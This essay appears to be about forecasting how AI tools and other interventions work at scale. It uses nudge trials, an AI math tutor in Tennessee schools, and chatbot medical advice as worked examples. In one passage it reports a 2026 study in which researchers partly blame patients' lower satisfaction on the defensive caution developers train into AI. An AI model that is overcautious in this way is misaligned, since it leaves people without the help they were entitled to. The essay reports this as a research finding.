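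Selective publication explains about 70% of the gap. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each treated group, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials, according to the 2020 version of the paper. In trials as small as the academic ones, only a large effect is statistically significant. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers wrote up and published a trial without a significant result only about one time in ten. The nudge units kept records of every trial, including the failures.

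If 70% of the 7.3-point gap comes from missing studies, a complete academic record would have shown an average effect of about 3.6 points. The routine programs achieved about 40% of that. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges, since academics more often spoke to people in person while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

Gains from human tutoring shrink by a similar amount in large programs. Kraft and colleagues reviewed 265 trials and found an average gain of 0.42 SD overall, 0.21 SD in American programs with 400 to 999 students, and 0.16 SD in American programs with 1,000 or more. Larger programs tended to have more students per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring. The evidence that selective publication contributed to the drop was mixed, so the drop may mostly reflect real changes in the tutoring.

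The size of the cut therefore depends on the trial that produced the estimate. A forecaster with only a small published trial might reasonably keep a quarter to a half of its effect. The effect from a large, preregistered trial in ordinary schools needs a much smaller cut, though some cut is still sensible if the research team helped the schools run the program.

Experience with routine programs seems to help people make this adjustment. The median forecaster in DellaVigna and Linos's survey guessed that the government nudges would raise take-up by 4 points, about three times the actual effect. The median guess among people who worked on nudges professionally was 1.95 points.

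### An AI tutor in remedial math

The quickest calculation starts with 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year in the Tennessee program. If half of the students are active, the average gain is:

0.14 × 0.50 = 0.07 SD

That is about a thirtieth of Bloom's "two sigma". It agrees with the 0.06 to 0.08 SD that Oreopoulos and Low measured, but the agreement is circular because the 0.14 is the measured second-year gain divided by 0.61, the share of terms that students spent in the program. The missing terms also weren't mainly a sign of low use, because students left the program when their scores had risen enough.

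A fair test needs an effect size from a different study. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026), the earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, covered more than 200,000 students over three years. It estimated the effect of practice from changes in practice time within the same schools and with the same teachers. A class that practiced for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD compared with no practice. At the recommended 30 minutes a week, or about 18 hours a year, the projected gain was 0.085 SD.

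Suppose the Tennessee district had wanted a forecast before the trial. The forecast would cover remedial math students' scores on the district's end-of-year math test. Students might practice for 6.6 to 18 hours. The gain per hour might be 0.0047 SD, the average in the earlier study, or as much as 0.0086 SD, as in its most efficient classrooms.

Multiplying the two low ends gives 0.03 SD, and multiplying the two high ends gives 0.15. Both extremes are unlikely, since the hours and the effect per hour would both have to be low or both be high. The middle of each range, about 11 hours and 0.0064 SD an hour, gives 0.07 SD. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value and the two are unrelated, there is an 80% chance that the product lies between about 0.04 and 0.12. Schools that protect practice time probably supervise it better too, which would make that range a little wider.

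The forecast needs little further discount for what students would have learned anyway. The earlier study already compared classes that practiced more with classes that practiced less, which presumably spent the time on other lessons.

In the trial's second year, students practiced for 10.8 hours and gained 0.084 SD, so the forecast would have been close on both. But this is a weak test, because the margin of error on the measured gain runs from about zero to 0.16 SD, and almost any number in the forecast range would have fallen within it.

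### More practice or a better tutor

The Tennessee sessions were already compulsory, but a school could require more. Students in the program were scheduled for more than two hours of sessions a week but practiced for only about 45 minutes, because schools shortened or canceled sessions for tests, assemblies and absent staff. Twice as much practice would fit into the existing timetable. A school could also make students work through each mistake with the tutor before going on.

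To compare these changes with a better tutor, we can assume that it doubles what a student learns from any exercise in which they use it. This is generous because the AI tutor that Oreopoulos and colleagues tested in NUMI added a little less to later scores than practice alone did. Students in Tennessee wrote to Khanmigo during 14% of exercises, and 56% of exercises included a mistake.

| Scenario | Hours of practice | Exercises with the tutor's help | Forecast gain |
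|---|---|---|---|
| Second year of the trial, tutor adds nothing | 10.8 | 14% | 0.07 SD |
| Better tutor, same habits | 10.8 | 14% | 0.08 SD |
| Better tutor, required after every mistake | 10.8 | 56% | 0.11 SD |
| Twice the practice, tutor adds nothing | 21.6 | 14% | 0.14 SD |
| Twice the practice and the better tutor after every mistake | 21.6 | 56% | 0.22 SD |

A much better tutor that students use as rarely as before adds only 0.01 SD. Even if it tripled what they learned from each exercise, it would add only 0.02 SD. Doubling the amount students practice adds 0.07 SD without any improvement in the AI. The tutor's quality starts to matter once students use it often, so making both changes adds more than the sum of their separate effects.

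The bottom row is probably too high, because it exceeds the 0.16 SD that human tutors achieve in the largest programs. The table also doesn't account for time. NUMI's tutor slowed students down, so students who used such a tutor after every mistake would finish fewer exercises in the same session.

*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) tested the effect of requiring more use in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, all of which had Khan Academy. Randomly chosen schools also got a staff member whose only job was to keep the internet running, protect the weekly practice time and supervise the class. Practice rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and math scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks.

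The extra practice totals about 21 hours. At the American rates, that would yield 0.10 to 0.18 SD, so the Indian students gained roughly three times as much per hour as those rates predict. The software may have replaced weaker teaching, and the staff member may have helped in ways besides increasing practice time. An American district shouldn't expect half a standard deviation, but the trial shows that schools can increase practice several-fold if someone is responsible for it.

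Evidence on better tutors is also encouraging, though it mostly comes from people who had agreed to be taught. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. The study counted differences of up to 0.25 SD as equivalent, a margin larger than any gain in the table. Still, if AI tutors already teach about as well as people, better AI teaching is probably not what a remedial class most needs.

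Some findings would change the forecast a good deal. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59) where instructors built AI into their own courses, measured mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. A similar result in middle schools would justify a much higher forecast. But students might barely use the software even with time set aside for it, as in the two trials by Robinson and colleagues. At five minutes a week, they would use it for about three hours a year and gain 0.02 SD.

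### Medical advice for 100 million people

Suppose 100 million people, a round but realistic number, ask a chatbot about their health in a given month. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) equates a quarter of American adults with just over 66 million people, so the 29% who told KFF that they use AI for health information at least monthly come to about 77 million in the United States alone.

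The outcome is how many of the 100 million end up in noticeably better or worse health because of that month's advice. Nobody has measured most of the steps in between, so the table marks which numbers are guesses.

| Step | Assumption | People | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about health this month | | 100 million | Round number near the survey figures |
| Have a decision that advice could change | 30% | 30 million | Guess |
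| Make a better plan because of the answer | 10% of those with a decision | 3 million | Guess that fits the Portuguese study of Ada |
| Make a worse plan because of the answer | 5% of those with a decision | 1.5 million | Guess that fits the same study |
| Carry out the new plan | Half | 1.5 million better, 750,000 worse | Ada users did what they planned about 45% of the time |
| Notice a difference in their health | 10% | 150,000 better, 75,000 worse | Guess |

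In the Portuguese study, about a third of people changed their plan, but the share with an appropriate plan rose by only five points. Many of the changes must therefore have either made the plan no better or canceled each other out. The assumption that 10% end up better off and 5% worse off gives the same net gain of five points.

The table counts only plans that changed because of the answer. It doesn't use the much higher share of people who say they follow a chatbot's advice, because some of them would have done the same thing anyway.

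About 2.25 million people, a little over two in every hundred users, do something different because of the chatbot. Of these, 150,000 end up healthier and 75,000 worse off, a net benefit of 75,000 people a month, or about one user in 1,300. A trial with a few thousand participants could not detect an effect that small. But if it recurred every month for a year, it would add up to 900,000 cases, with some people counted more than once.

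The share of users with a decision to make, which I guessed was 30%, could easily be 15% or 45%. The guess that one changed action in ten affects health could also be far too high or too low. Errors in these guesses would change the size of the result, but only an error in the split between better and worse plans could turn a benefit into a harm. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people without one. If 10% of plans got better and 10% got worse, the net benefit would be zero. In Kopka's trial, a symptom checker improved people's choices by about 11 points. If 16% of plans got better and 5% got worse, the net benefit would be 165,000 people a month.

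Counting the people helped and harmed also gives every harm and benefit equal weight. But staying home with a heart attack does much more harm than getting a rash cream a week sooner does good. With the numbers in the table, the benefits and harms cancel out if the average harm is twice as large as the average benefit. If it is three times as large, people would be better off overall without the advice.

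*Directional AI Advice*, a 2026 study, measured the effect of offering patients a chatbot, which can be compared with this forecast. It gave randomly chosen patients access and then checked their medical records. Access did not materially change whether they kept appointments, bought their medicines or completed diagnostic tests. Patients with the chatbot were less satisfied, found communication with their doctors less smooth and said they were less likely to follow medical advice. The researchers attribute this partly to the defensive caution that developers train into AI.

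These results fit a forecast in which only two users in a hundred change what they do, but not one in which free advice soon transforms how most patients behave. A trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to detect a change of two percentage points in something that half of patients already do. The study also followed patients who already had a doctor, and a chatbot might do more for people who have nobody else to ask.

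Repeating Bean's trial with current models and real symptoms would provide the most useful new evidence, since it would improve the estimate of better and worse plans. Products are also changing. In July 2026 OpenAI began offering Health in ChatGPT to American adults, and its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a service that connects to users' health data. One of the main problems in the British trial was that the chatbots relied on what people remembered to mention, and a chatbot with access to a patient's test results and medicines relies on that less.

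### Where discounts go wrong

The measured effect of offering people a tool already includes those who ignored it, so a forecaster who discounts that effect again for low use will end up too low. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and about 70% did. On a test a week later, taken without AI, that whole group, including those who had not used AI, scored 0.21 SD higher than the control group, which had studied without it.

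The 0.21 SD is an average that already includes the 30% of students who were allowed to use AI and didn't. Multiplying it by 0.70, which gives 0.15 SD, discounts for them twice. If those students gained nothing, the average gain for students who used AI was about 0.30 SD. Kraft and colleagues also preferred estimates of the effect of offering tutoring, so their 0.16 SD for large programs needs no further cut for students who skip sessions.

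Adjusting a trial's result is right when the forecaster expects more or less use than in the trial. If a college expects 35% of its students to use AI, half the share in the trial, it can halve the result to about 0.10 SD. For the Tennessee trial, which recorded practice time, the forecaster can adjust the hours in the same way.

England's online symptom checker is a closer match for the medical example than free online courses are, even though the courses' completion rates are famous and well documented. Of the people who start an assessment on the symptom checker, 95% finish it, while about 3% of participants finished the Harvard and MIT courses. If we applied the 3% rate to the medical example, only 3 million of the 100 million users would have any chance of benefiting. That is far too few, because someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together has finished as soon as she reads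 the reply, whereas a student who leaves a course in the second week misses the rest of it.

People also seem to keep coming back to chatbots, whereas most MOOC students didn't return to their courses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, over time. The course figures are still a fair guide when someone uses a chatbot in place of a course, such as an adult teaching himself statistics with no deadline and nobody checking his progress. In that case, the 15% completion rate among students who said they intended to finish is a better starting point than 3%.

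A forecast can be wrong because it assumes that use will stay at today's level or because it assumes too much growth. A forecast made in June 2024 that monthly use of AI for health would stay at KFF's figure of 17% would have been about 40% too low by May 2026. In Tennessee, average practice rose from 5.7 hours in the first year of the trial to 10.8 in the second, with the same software. But Khan Academy halved its projection of Khanmigo's users within a month, and students did not write to Khanmigo more often when its chat window opened automatically.

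A forecast for 2030 should therefore include a range for future use and the factors that would change it, such as a new timetable, a staff member in charge or a chatbot that starts the conversation. It should also account for new users who differ from current ones. If monthly use of AI for health rises from 29% of adults to 50%, the new users may include more people with no regular doctor, who could benefit more from good advice but also be harmed more by bad advice.
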